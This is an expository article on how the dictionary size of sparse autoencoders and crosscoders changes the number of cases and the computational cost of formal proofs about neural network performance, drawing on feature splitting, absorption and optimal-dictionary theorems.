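# Sparse autoencoder size and the number of cases in proofs about neural networks

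## What a case is, and how a sparse autoencoder supplies cases

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. People usually judge a network by testing it on a sample of inputs. A proof is stronger because it uses the weights to guarantee something about the network's average performance over every input in a specified set. Such proofs tend to be extremely long, but sorting the inputs into cases can shorten them. A case is a set of inputs that a single argument handles together. Researchers have recently tried to take the cases from a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that breaks the first network's internal activity into simpler parts. Whoever trains the sparse autoencoder chooses how many parts it has, and the parts themselves change with that choice. It is therefore unclear whether the number of cases is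 a fact about the network or only reflects the chosen number of parts.

### Proofs, bounds and cases

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the kind of proof at issue. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what algorithm it runs.) They fix a distribution of inputs with correct answers and a scoring rule, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The theorem to prove then has the form

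average score of the network ≥ b

and the number b is the bound, as in "accuracy is at least 95%". A bound is tight when it lies close to the true average and vacuous when it says nothing, as "accuracy is at least 0%" does. For a loss, where lower is better, the inequality turns round and b becomes a ceiling.

The proof consists of a program that reads the weights and returns a number, and a general argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the true average score. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network. The run is far longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the program's computation. They do not count the effort of finding the proof. Jason Gross, the lead author, told Daniel Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a March 2025 episode of the AXRP podcast, that, for the same reason,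 training a sparse autoencoder does not add to the proof length.

The most obvious program runs the network on every input and averages the scores. This brute-force proof gives the exact answer, but it is long. Gross and colleagues' main test network reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest, so it has 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Checking them all takes about a minute. Each additional number multiplies the work by 64, so five numbers would take about an hour and six about three days. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. Checking half the inputs and counting the rest as wrong halves the proof's length, but the bound cannot exceed 50%.

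Splitting the inputs into cases can take much less computation than brute force and still give a useful bound. For example, checking a network that classifies four-digit strings as even or odd takes 10,000 runs by brute force. If the weights show that the output depends on the last digit, apart from a small disturbance from the other three, a proof can use ten cases, one per last digit. For each case, it computes the largest disturbance that any first three digits could cause. If the network's margin in favour of the right answer is larger than that, the network is correct on all 1,000 strings in the case. If not, the proof has to count all 1,000 as wrong. When nine cases pass and one fails, the lower bound on accuracy is 90%, even if the network classifies all 10,000 strings correctly.

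In general, if case i contains a share pᵢ of the inputs and the network scores at least bᵢ on every input in it, the bound is

b = p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + …

with one term for each case. The brute-force proof is the extreme in which every input is its own case. Fewer and larger cases make the proof shorter and usually loosen the bound, because the argument has to assume the worst about whatever it leaves unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe tightness and compactness as two goals in tension, and regard an explanation of a network as good if it improves the available trade-off between them.

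In the even-number example, the cases came from a person who already understood the network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to larger proofs, because until now somebody had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. A sparse autoencoder is attractive because it produces a list of candidate cases automatically.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

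The simplest source of cases would be the network's own neurons. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, its activations, and a case could be all the inputs to which a given neuron responds. This works badly in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and it is hard to see what single argument would cover all four.

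The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. On this account, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. A layer with d neurons has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, in which a reading along one direction also picks up a faint signal from the others. Interference is a smaller problem when features are rare, because two overlapping features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions to store five features. It kept only the two most important features when features were common, but stored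 extra ones along overlapping directions when they were rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adds to the definition the condition that some specified kind of decoder must be able to read each feature back to within a stated error.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It takes the activations x of one layer, converts them into a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds x from that list:

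encoder: f = σ(Ex + e)

decoder: x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, e and c are learned offsets, and σ is a simple function that sets negative values (and in some designs small positive ones) to zero. Training minimises the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, S measures how far f is from being mostly zeros, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Bricken and colleagues used the sum of the entries of f for S. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest entries.

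Each entry of f is a latent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues count a latent as active on an input when its entry is above zero (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025). Each latent has a column in D, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Calling a unit a latent does not imply that it matches a feature of the network. The dictionary size n, also called the width, is the total number of latents in the SAE, and k, often written L0, is the number active on a typical input. For a language model, "input" here means one token together with the text before it, because the SAE processes one token position at a time.

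Nothing in the network determines n. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. Shi and colleagues stress that the width is a setting, distinct from the number of features, which is unknown. They cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were in use. They also cite a warning from the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, that having 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features.

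A crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on the activations of several layers at once, is more useful for proofs. Its encoder sums contributions from all the layers to produce a single list of latents, and a separate decoder for each layer reconstructs that layer's activations from the list. The same latents therefore describe an input throughout the network. The crosscoders in *Interactions between crosscoder features* are trained on a small story-writing model whose main activation vector has 768 entries, and most have n = 1,536 and k = 20.

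### How latents change with dictionary size

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. A small dictionary might have a single latent for weather, while a larger one has separate latents for rain, snow and wind. Used as cases, these three latents can cover the same inputs as the single weather latent. Bricken and colleagues coined the term after finding one latent for base64 text (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits) in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in one of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384.

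Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for the names of months and a narrower one for "August". Every mention of August is a mention of a month, so both should be active on it. But the SAE can use one fewer active latent by building the "month" direction into the August latent and leaving the month latent silent there. The reconstruction is just as good and the sparsity penalty is lower. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term, reports a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE that responds to words beginning with S but stays silent on "short", where a latent for that word represents the first letter instead. A proof that defined the case as "words beginning with S" would be wrong about which inputs the latent covers. It has to define the case as the inputs on which the latent is active, whatever its label.

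Composition means that one latent stands for a combination of independent features. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can give each colour and each shape a latent, six in all, and describe a blue square with two active latents. A larger one can give each of the nine combinations its own latent. A blue square then needs only one active latent, which lowers the sparsity penalty. With ten colours and ten shapes, the small dictionary would need 20 latents and the larger one 100, although the network represents the same 20 features either way.

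### Which number describes the network?

In the conversation with Filan, Gross said that a proof in some sense begins with case analysis, and that in crosscoders "each feature [latent] in some sense corresponds to a case". The same holds for SAEs. The proposal is to work out once what each latent does as it passes through the network, whereas brute force would follow every input separately. This saves work because a crosscoder has far fewer latents than a large dataset has inputs.

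But two dictionaries of different sizes, trained on the same network, give different lists of cases, so base64 text might count as one case, three or many. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features, which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary's size were unlimited. Smaller dictionaries would then be coarse summaries of that set, and the number of features in it would be the natural number of cases to report. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further, and they doubt that SAEs find such a set.

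Requiring a proof to be correct does not determine how many cases it should have. The proof in *Interactions between crosscoder features* works with any list of latent values for an input and checks how far the decoded activations are from the real ones. A poor list makes the bound looser but not false. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 latents could therefore both yield valid proofs about the same network, with different lengths and bounds.

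### Latents are not a partition

The formula for b above assumes that every input falls into exactly one case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a simple kind of explanation that satisfies this assumption by dividing the inputs into clusters and representing each cluster by one typical member. But when the cases come from latents and k = 20, a typical input belongs to 20 cases at once, so the shares pᵢ add up to about 20 instead of 1.

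Treating each exact set of active latents, or activation pattern, as a case would restore a true partition. But 1,536 latents allow about 2 × 10⁴⁵ different sets of 20. Only the patterns that occur in the data would need checking, though if nearly every input has its own pattern, the proof amounts to brute force, checking almost every input separately. Gross's preferred compromise is to compare the strongest latent at each point in the network with each of the others. This means checking pairs of latents, so the work grows with n². The same dictionary gives 1,536 cases if we count latents and about 1.18 million if we count pairs, so a case count means little without its unit.

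*Interactions between crosscoder features* measures how much of the total signal reaching each neuron in the model comes from that neuron's strongest latent. In ordinary crosscoders the average share is 30%, so an argument that ignored the overlap and treated each input as belonging only to its strongest latent would leave most of that signal unexplained.

Poorly rebuilt inputs are a further difficulty. On some inputs the active latents together give only a rough copy of the activations, and a sound proof has to cover those inputs as well. The crosscoder proof does so with an error allowance that it carries from layer to layer:

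error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two sets of activations. The new error is the error in predicting this layer's output from the latents, including their effects on one another. When K is above 1, a small mismatch in an early layer can grow into a large allowance by the last layer. With current crosscoders, the allowance is so large that the bound for a whole model is vacuous, although the bound for a single multilayer perceptron layer is not. A larger dictionary usually lowers the average reconstruction error, but Shi and colleagues report evidence that it still does badly on most of the contexts that a small dictionary reconstructs badly.

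## How dictionary size enters the length of a proof

In 2025 Gross proposed a way to turn a crosscoder into a proof about a language model's average loss on a fixed dataset, and explained it to Filan a few weeks into the project. In such a proof, a larger dictionary slightly increases the space needed to store the data and greatly increases the work needed to check how latents affect one another. Those checks can grow until they take more computation than running the model on the whole dataset.

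### From a crosscoder to a proof

The proof starts from an encoded copy of the dataset. Whoever prepares it runs the model on every text, passes the activations to the crosscoder, and records which latents are active on each token and how strongly. This takes more computation than the brute-force proof, but that computation is part of the search and does not count towards the proof's length, while the finished record does. Identifying k active latents out of n takes about k log₂ n bits per token, and each latent's strength takes a fixed number of bits more. With n = 1,536 and k = 20, the identities take about 212 bits per token, and a dictionary 64 times as large would add only 120 bits.

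Next, the checking program computes the loss the model would have if the crosscoder described it perfectly. It decodes each token's latents into activations for the last layer and applies the model's unembedding, the matrix that turns those activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program computes the loss from these scores and doesn't need to run any of the earlier layers.

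The rest of the proof bounds the difference between this idealised model and the real one. At the input, the program decodes the latents into activations for the point before the first layer and compares them with the token's actual embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up for that token. If the largest gap in the dataset is ε₀, every real input lies within ε₀ of its decoded version.

From there, by the rule from *Interactions between crosscoder features* given earlier, each layer multiplies the allowance by its stretching factor K and adds a new error, δ. To find δ, feed the decoded activations into the layer and measure how far its output is from the activations that the crosscoder decodes for the next layer. For a model with four layers and the same K in each, this works out as

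ε₄ ≤ K⁴ε₀ + K³δ₁ + K²δ₂ + Kδ₃ + δ₄

With K = 3, the final allowance includes the input error multiplied by 81 and the first layer's error multiplied by 27. K depends only on the network, so a better dictionary can shrink ε₀ and the δ terms but cannot change the multipliers.

The program could find every δ exactly by running each layer on each token's decoded activations, but that would take as much work as brute force. The proof saves computation only if it can bound δ without running the layers separately for every token.

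### Why the proof compares pairs of latents

Gross's shortcut relies on the linear interaction assumption, which says that a layer's response to several latents together is close to the sum of its responses to each one alone. If this held exactly, the program could run each of the n latents through the network once, at a range of strengths, and then look up k results for each token. *Interactions between crosscoder features* therefore splits δ into a separate mismatch for each latent and an interaction error for their combined effect. Each latent's mismatch depends on a single number, its strength, so it is easy to tabulate in advance.

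The interaction error comes from the non-linear parts of the network. A typical neuron applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose two latents contribute 3 and 2 to a neuron's input. Separately they produce outputs of 3 and 2, and together they produce 5, so the assumption holds. If they contribute 3 and −2 instead, the separate outputs are 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The joint output is 1, so the assumption is wrong by 2.

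In principle, any subset of the active latents could have a joint effect of its own, and 20 active latents have more than a million subsets. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides from Gross's team, draws a consequence for the training of SAEs. The usual sparsity penalty adds up the strengths of the latents, f₁ + f₂ + …, and the slides describe it as "almost fine" if the rest of the network treats the latents additively. For a non-linear network they suggest the product

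(1 + f₁)(1 + f₂)(1 + f₃)…

or its logarithm. Multiplied out, the product has one term for every subset of active latents, so it penalises the combinations that a proof might have to examine.

When Filan asked why a proof should examine pairs of latents, Gross replied that it could in theory skip them and add up a separate error for each latent, but that the errors would be "horrendous". The proof would have to treat every active latent as if it were the strongest. With 100 active latents, the argument about any one of them would include 99 full-size error terms and could not take into account which latent a neuron mainly responds to. Comparing the strongest latent with each of the others makes that possible. If the neuron does respond mainly to one latent, the others add little, and summing their contributions gives a usable bound.

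Triples would give an even tighter bound but take much more computation, because a dictionary of 1,536 latents has 603 million possible triples, about 500 times as many as it has pairs. Gross saw no reason to expect that most of the network would need triples, and proposed using the size of the pairwise errors to find the places that do. He compared this to the way physicists often describe a system by its linear behaviour plus the first correction. *Interactions between crosscoder features* later generalised the method to the m strongest latents at each neuron, so the computation needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially only with m.

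### The cost, and where brute force becomes cheaper

Let T be the number of tokens in the dataset, v the size of the vocabulary, d the number of entries in an activation vector and F the cost of running the network on one token. Leaving out factors for numerical precision, the length of the proof is roughly

T × (k log n + (v + k)d) + n² × F

The part multiplied by T is the dataset term, which covers storing the encoded data, decoding it and computing the scores. The n² part is the pair term, which amounts to one run of the network, or forward pass, for each pair of latents. Doubling n adds only about k bits per token to the dataset term but quadruples the pair term.

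Brute force takes T × F computation, so the pair term is smaller only when the number of latents, n, is below the square root of the number of tokens, T. For 300 million tokens, the limit is about 17,300 latents. A dictionary of 34 million latents, like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, would need a dataset of more than 10¹⁵ tokens for its pair term to match brute force.

The dataset term lowers the limit further, from 17,300 latents to about 14,400. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has about 124 million weights, and about 39 million of them are in the unembedding. Applying the unembedding to every token therefore takes nearly a third of the work of brute force, before the program compares any latents. Training the crosscoder to reconstruct the output scores as well would remove most of this work, because the program could then build the scores directly from the k active latents.

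Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, each on 300 million tokens. The table shows how quickly the pair term grows across these dictionaries, and compares n² with the computation brute force would need on a dataset of that size.

| Latents (n) | Active latents per token (k) | Reconstruction error | n², in millions | Pair term as a share of brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
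| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.59 | 0.2% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 2.36 | 0.8% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 9.44 | 3.1% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 37.7 | 12.6% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 151 | 50% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 604 | 201% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 2,416 | 805% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 9,664 | 3,221% |

From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the pair term grows 16,384-fold, although the network is the same. The number of active latents barely changes after the first few sizes, and k log n, the part of the dataset term that depends on n, only about doubles. The reconstruction error falls by 58%. Each doubling of n quadruples the pair term, but the first reduces the error by 18% and the last by only 6%.

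These percentages only illustrate the arithmetic, because nobody could build the proof from these dictionaries. Each dictionary covers a single layer, but the argument needs a crosscoder, which covers several. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders.

### What the project has built since

The crosscoders that the project later trained are small enough that the pair term takes little compute. With n = 1,536, n² is about 2.4 million, so checking every pair would take about as much compute as running the model on one token from each of the 2.1 million stories in the training set.

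*Interactions between crosscoder features*, published in June 2026, also gives an explicit formula for the interaction error in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that contains the ReLU neurons. For each neuron and token, the formula adds up the absolute contributions of all the latents except the one that contributes most. Each contribution is the latent's strength multiplied by a number that depends only on the weights. A program can therefore prepare a table of these numbers, with one row per latent and one column per neuron, and look up k rows for each token. The size of the table grows with n rather than n². The program still has to do some work on every token, but adding up 20 table entries per neuron is far less work than the 768 multiplications otherwise needed to compute the neuron's input.

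Attention layers also involve pairs of latents. How much one token draws on an earlier one depends on a score for that pair of positions. The score expands into a sum over pairs of latents, one active at the position receiving information and one at the position supplying it. The weights fix a coefficient for each pair of latents, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes computing all of these coefficients in advance. Because the order of the pair matters, a dictionary of n = 1,536 latents needs all n², or about 2.4 million, coefficients for each attention head (one of several units that compute such scores in parallel). In an example text, most coefficients between the active latents were small and one pair stood out, which suggests that a short list of pairs might be enough.

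Computing a coefficient also takes much less computation than a forward pass. For a standard model with 768-entry activations, filling the tables for all the heads takes about 1/9,000 of the work of n² forward passes. If the whole proof could use tables like these, the break-even point would rise from about 17,000 latents to more than a million. It is not known whether it can. The project has not yet worked out what attention does with the information it moves, and it has not treated layer normalisation, which rescales the activations between steps.

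The researchers also tried to make the interactions smaller. They added a penalty to the crosscoder's training that discourages every contribution to a neuron except the largest. The strongest latent's average share of the signal rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 92% with a 25% increase. In one test, they kept only the strongest latent at each neuron in the model's second layer. A crosscoder with a moderate penalty retained 63% of the performance of its full reconstruction, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The trade-off between share and reconstruction was similar in dictionaries up to eight times the width of the model.

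This treatment works poorly for some networks. In a small network that does modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock), each neuron has both a sine and a cosine component, and the computation needs the two together. The reconstruction broke down in this network once the penalty pushed the share above 60%. An argument that follows one latent per neuron here leaves out something the network uses, and training the dictionary differently cannot remove the need for pairs.

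### Three ways of counting cases

The n² formula includes every possible pair of latents, even those that are never active together. In the GPT-2 series, the number of possible pairs rises from about 295,000 in the smallest dictionary to 4.8 billion in the largest, while the number of active pairs on a token with an average number of active latents rises only from about 600 to 940. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most latents in SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B are independent of one another, but a small fraction form clusters whose members occur together more often than they would by chance. Both the rate of co-occurrence and the size of the clusters fall as the dictionary grows.

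One could count latents, pairs of latents that are active together, or activation patterns. Small examples show that changing the dictionary can move these three counts in different directions. The comparison below is derived from the definitions and is not a published result.

Leask and colleagues use an example with three colours and three shapes. If every input has one colour and one shape, the small dictionary's six latents form nine co-active pairs and nine activation patterns. In the larger dictionary, only one of the nine combined latents is active at a time, so there are no co-active pairs. There are still nine patterns because the larger dictionary separates the same nine kinds of input.

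Whether the larger dictionary shortens the proof depends on which pairs of latents have to be checked. If the proof checks each latent once and then each co-active pair, the small dictionary requires 6 + 9 = 15 checks and the larger one 9 + 0 = 9. If it checks every pair, co-active or not, the number of pairs rises from 15 to 36.

With more attributes, composition becomes expensive on any count. Suppose that each input has a colour, a shape and a size, with ten possible values for each. Separate latents number 30, with 300 co-active pairs, while the composed dictionary needs 1,000 latents. In general, m attributes with c values each give

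mc latents, ½m(m − 1)c² co-active pairs and cᵐ patterns

when the latents are separate, and cᵐ latents when they are composed. A proof that can rely on pairs avoids the exponential growth in m. A dictionary that gives every combination its own latent brings it back, and in the extreme each distinct input has a latent to itself, a limit that some theorems about sparse dictionaries predict.

Absorption behaves similarly. Suppose a dictionary has a broad "animal" latent and three narrower ones for cats, dogs and horses, and each input mentions one animal. Without absorption, a cat activates both "animal" and "cat", while an animal without its own latent activates only "animal". That gives four latents, three co-active pairs and four patterns. With full absorption, the "animal" latent is inactive on cats, dogs and horses, so there are no co-active pairs, but there are still four latents and four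 patterns. *Broken Latents* reports that, in a small experiment with known features where one feature never occurred without a broader one, the broader feature's latent was active only when the narrower feature was absent.

Suppose a latent splits because the larger dictionary distinguishes inputs that the smaller one did not. The three base64 latents that replaced a single one respond to letters, to digits and to encoded ordinary text. If nothing else in the smaller dictionary separated these inputs, the split increases both the number of latents and the number of patterns from one to three.

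| Change of dictionary | Latents | Co-active pairs | Activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate colours and shapes become combinations | 6 → 9 | 9 → 0 | 9 → 9 |
| A broad latent loses three narrower cases to absorption | 4 → 4 | 3 → 0 | 4 → 4 |
| A latent splits in three on a new distinction | 1 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 3 |

The colours and the animals are examples of regrouping, in which the new dictionary sorts the inputs into the same sets as before but assigns latents to those sets differently. The base64 split is a refinement, in which inputs that used to share a pattern no longer do. Refinement always raises the number of patterns, whereas regrouping can change the number of latents or pairs without changing the number of patterns. A larger dictionary has therefore not necessarily found more distinctions in the network.

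Telling which kind of change has taken place requires comparing the patterns on actual inputs, because the latents' labels are not enough. If the small dictionary also had a general latent for digits, and that latent was active on digits in base64 text, the dictionary's patterns already separated base64 digits from base64 letters. A new "base64 digits" latent would then be a regrouping. Real dictionaries are also likely to mix the two kinds of change, since Leask and colleagues find both overlapping and new latents in larger SAEs. Two dictionaries may even each separate some inputs that the other groups together.

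Patterns are also an imperfect unit. Suppose the animal latent is active on some mentions of cats but not others. Cats now produce two patterns, "cat" alone and "cat" with "animal", and the total rises from four to five. This is a refinement by the definition, but the new boundary may only reflect the threshold at which the SAE switches a latent off.

Counting patterns also leaves out how strongly each latent is active. Replacing separate "blue" and "square" latents with a single "blue square" latent leaves one number in place of two. If the network represents a deep blue more strongly than a pale one, regardless of shape, that one number cannot accurately reproduce both the blue part and the square part. The reconstruction error rises and the bound loosens, even though the number of patterns has not changed.

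### Counts mean little without a fixed bound

In the earlier example of four-digit strings, ten cases gave a bound of 90% because the argument failed for one last digit. Splitting the failed case by its third digit gives 19 cases. If nine of the ten new cases pass, the bound rises to 99%. A bound of 0% would need no cases at all. These proofs are all correct and concern the same network, so the number of cases needed depends on the bound required.

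Topos Institute's slides compare proofs by plotting the accuracy each one guarantees against the computation needed to check it. The straight line from a trivial proof at one end to brute force at the other shows what a proof achieves by running the network on only some of the inputs. A set of cases has captured something about the network if its proof lies above that line. To compare two dictionaries, one should therefore fix a bound and compare the computation needed to check each proof, or fix the computation and see which proof gives the tighter bound.

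Case counts based only on n and k miss important differences between the penalised and ordinary crosscoders, which have the same n and k. At one setting of the penalty, the strongest latent's share of the signal is 80% instead of 30%, and the reconstruction loss is 20% higher. The interaction part of the allowance therefore shrinks and the reconstruction part grows, while the case count stays the same.

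Comparing dictionaries only by their number of latents can also mislead in the other direction, by making a larger dictionary look wasteful. The largest GPT-2 dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but less than half the reconstruction error. With that lower error, it might be possible to prove some bounds that can't be proved with the smaller dictionary.

Even with the cases fixed, the bound depends on how precise the proof's arithmetic is. For one matrix product in the small network that finds the largest of several numbers, the slides list four ways to bound the same quantity. The exact calculation gives about 1.8, a simple estimate gives about 2.0, and a method that works through the matrices one at a time gives about 97. A loose bound may therefore come from arithmetic simplified to save computation rather than from a poor choice of cases.

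For full language models, Gross expected the error allowance to outweigh everything else. He told Filan that the bounds would "almost certainly" be vacuous unless the number of features came close to the number of data points. He made this forecast in the first weeks of the project and had not proved it, but the crosscoders built since have not contradicted it.

If the forecast is right, the proposal in its present form cannot take less computation than brute force. The texts that Leask and colleagues used have at most 128 tokens each, so 300 million tokens make at least 2.3 million texts. If each text counts as one data point, a dictionary at the break-even size of 17,300 latents has less than 1% of the latents that Gross thought necessary. With 2.3 million latents, the pair term would take about 18,000 times as much computation as brute force. Even with the much smaller amount of computation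 that the attention tables need, it would take about twice as much as brute force.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* suggests two possible improvements, a different breakdown of the interaction error and clustering of the input tokens. With clustering, the proof could use a separate allowance for each group of similar tokens instead of a single worst case for the whole dataset. According to the paper, such improvements would probably make the proof longer. Clustering would also add a second set of cases, chosen separately from the latents, so the number of clusters could change without changing the dictionary.

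## Theorems that predict endless splitting

A larger dictionary may split a latent because the network makes the finer distinction, or only because the split lowers the training loss. Several mathematical results show that the loss alone can produce both splitting and absorption. They mostly concern dictionaries trained with the usual penalty on the latents' total strength. With unlimited latents, this loss is lowest when nearly every input has its own latent. A proof that took its cases from such a dictionary would work through almost the same list as a brute-force proof.

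### Absorption lowers the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged

Chanin and colleagues analyse a pair of features, a parent and a child, where the child occurs only when the parent does. For example, the parent could be "the word begins with S" and the child "the word is 'short'". The network represents the parent by a direction u and the child by a direction v. These are at right angles and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. If we ignore all other features, the activations are u for "sun" and u + v for "short".

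The SAE has one latent for each feature. Chanin and colleagues let a single number δ set the weights of both, from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption:

parent latent: strength = ReLU((u − δv) · x), decoder direction = u

child latent: strength = ReLU(v · x), decoder direction = v + δu

| Input | Parent latent | Child latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" (u) | 1 | 0 | u |
| "short" (u + v) | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v |

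The reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of δ, but the penalty changes. If a share r of the inputs contains both features and a share s contains only the parent, then

average penalty = r(2 − δ) + s

and every increase in δ lowers it. If the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, full absorption reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The parent latent is then silent on "short". A proof that took its cases from the latents would move "short" to a different case, although nothing in the network has changed.

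The derivation compares only dictionaries that differ in δ, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, it does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. It also lets the child's decoder direction grow to a length of √2, whereas many SAEs fix every direction at length 1. Fixing the lengths weakens the effect but does not remove it. With fixed lengths, the child latent needs a strength of √(1 + δ²), and the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to about 1.41 rather than to 1.

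The assumption that features always have the same strength matters more. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent feature's strength vary in a simulation, they found partial absorption. With the child feature present, the parent latent was weakly active (0.22) when the parent feature had strength 1 and inactive when it had strength 0.75. Inputs with the same two features can therefore produce two activation patterns, depending on the parent feature's strength.

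Two later analyses also trace absorption to the training objective. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies create absorbing solutions across many dictionary-learning methods. These solutions are partial minima, where changing one set of weights while holding the rest fixed cannot lower the loss. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to penalising each input separately, because the loss then does not favour using the same latent for the same feature on different inputs. Adding a term that rewards consistency across a batch of inputs reduced both splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction. If changing the loss alone can reduce splitting, at least some of the splitting does not come from the network.

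### Why an optimal dictionary cannot contain a strict hierarchy

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) works out what must be true of any dictionary that no small change can improve. Dorrell uses the usual loss, with the penalty weight written as 2λ to simplify later formulas, and fixes the length of every decoder direction at 1. The analysis leaves out the encoder and assumes that each input gets the best possible nonnegative strengths.

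The resulting condition relates the directions of the latents to the inputs on which they are active. For a given latent A, each input on which A is off defines a point with one coordinate for every other latent. That coordinate is the other latent's strength on the input, divided by its average strength over the whole dataset. Another point has coordinates 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between A's direction and the direction of each other latent. In an optimal dictionary, this point must lie in the convex hull of the input points, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

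With only two latents, A and B, the hull is a range of numbers and the condition becomes

lowest ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ highest

where "lowest" and "highest" are the extremes of B's relative strength while A is off. If both latents are off on some input, the lowest value is 0 and the left-hand inequality always holds. For directions at right angles, 1 − cos θ is 1, so B must reach at least its average strength on some input where A is off. This is easy for a sparse latent, because its average includes all the inputs on which it is silent. A latent that is active on 5% of inputs typically has 20 times its average strength when it is active.

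Dorrell gives "dog" and "labrador" as a pair that fails the condition. Every labrador is a dog, so the labrador latent is never active while the dog latent is off, and the highest value is 0. The condition can then hold only if 1 − cos θ is also 0, which means the two latents point in the same direction. Two latents with different directions therefore cannot form a strict hierarchy in an optimal dictionary.

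A small adjustment shows why. Suppose we turn the dog latent down on every labrador by a small fraction ε of the labrador latent's strength, and add ε times the dog direction to the labrador direction. The reconstruction stays the same. For each unit of labrador strength, the dog latent's penalty falls by ε and the labrador latent's penalty rises by about ε cos θ. It rises because the labrador direction is now longer, and rescaling it to length 1 requires a greater strength. The net saving, ε(1 − cos θ), is positive whenever the directions differ. This adjustment is the first step of the absorption that Chanin and colleagues described, but it works at any angle and does not assume constant strengths.

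Latents for mutually exclusive categories don't have this problem. Dorrell shows that they satisfy the condition when their directions are at right angles and some inputs belong to none of the categories. Splitting produces such categories by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed. Absorption produces them by keeping a dog latent that is active only on dogs whose breed has no latent. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the new categories is "none of the others".

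The loss pushes a dictionary towards exclusive categories whether or not the network represents dogs and labradors as a hierarchy, so the absence of a general dog latent is not evidence that the network lacks a dog feature. A smaller dictionary does not solve this problem, because if it has no room for a labrador latent, an optimal dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are at right angles in the network.

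### The limit of a very wide dictionary

A new latent can lower the penalty in the same way whenever two latents are active together. Suppose an input activates two latents at right angles with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty proportional to 7. Their sum is a vector of length 5, so a new latent pointing along it would give the same reconstruction with a penalty proportional to 5. If the loss doesn't penalize the number of latents, adding such a latent always lowers the loss.

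Bach, Mairal and Ponce proved the general result in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (2008). With this penalty and no limit on the size of the dictionary, one optimal dictionary is a copy of the data, in which every data point has its own entry and activates nothing else. The result holds for any measure of the length of a dictionary entry, so it should also cover crosscoders trained with the same kind of penalty, where each latent has a direction in every layer.

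*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) made the argument informally for SAEs. Bricken and colleagues had found many latents for the word "the" in different kinds of text, such as mathematics and physics, and suspected that the network had even finer features. Till suggested that the network might have only a feature for "the" and a feature for each kind of text, and that the SAE had learned latents for their combinations, as in the example of the blue square. A wider dictionary would then have room for rarer combinations, so its latents would become more specific even if the network had no finer features.

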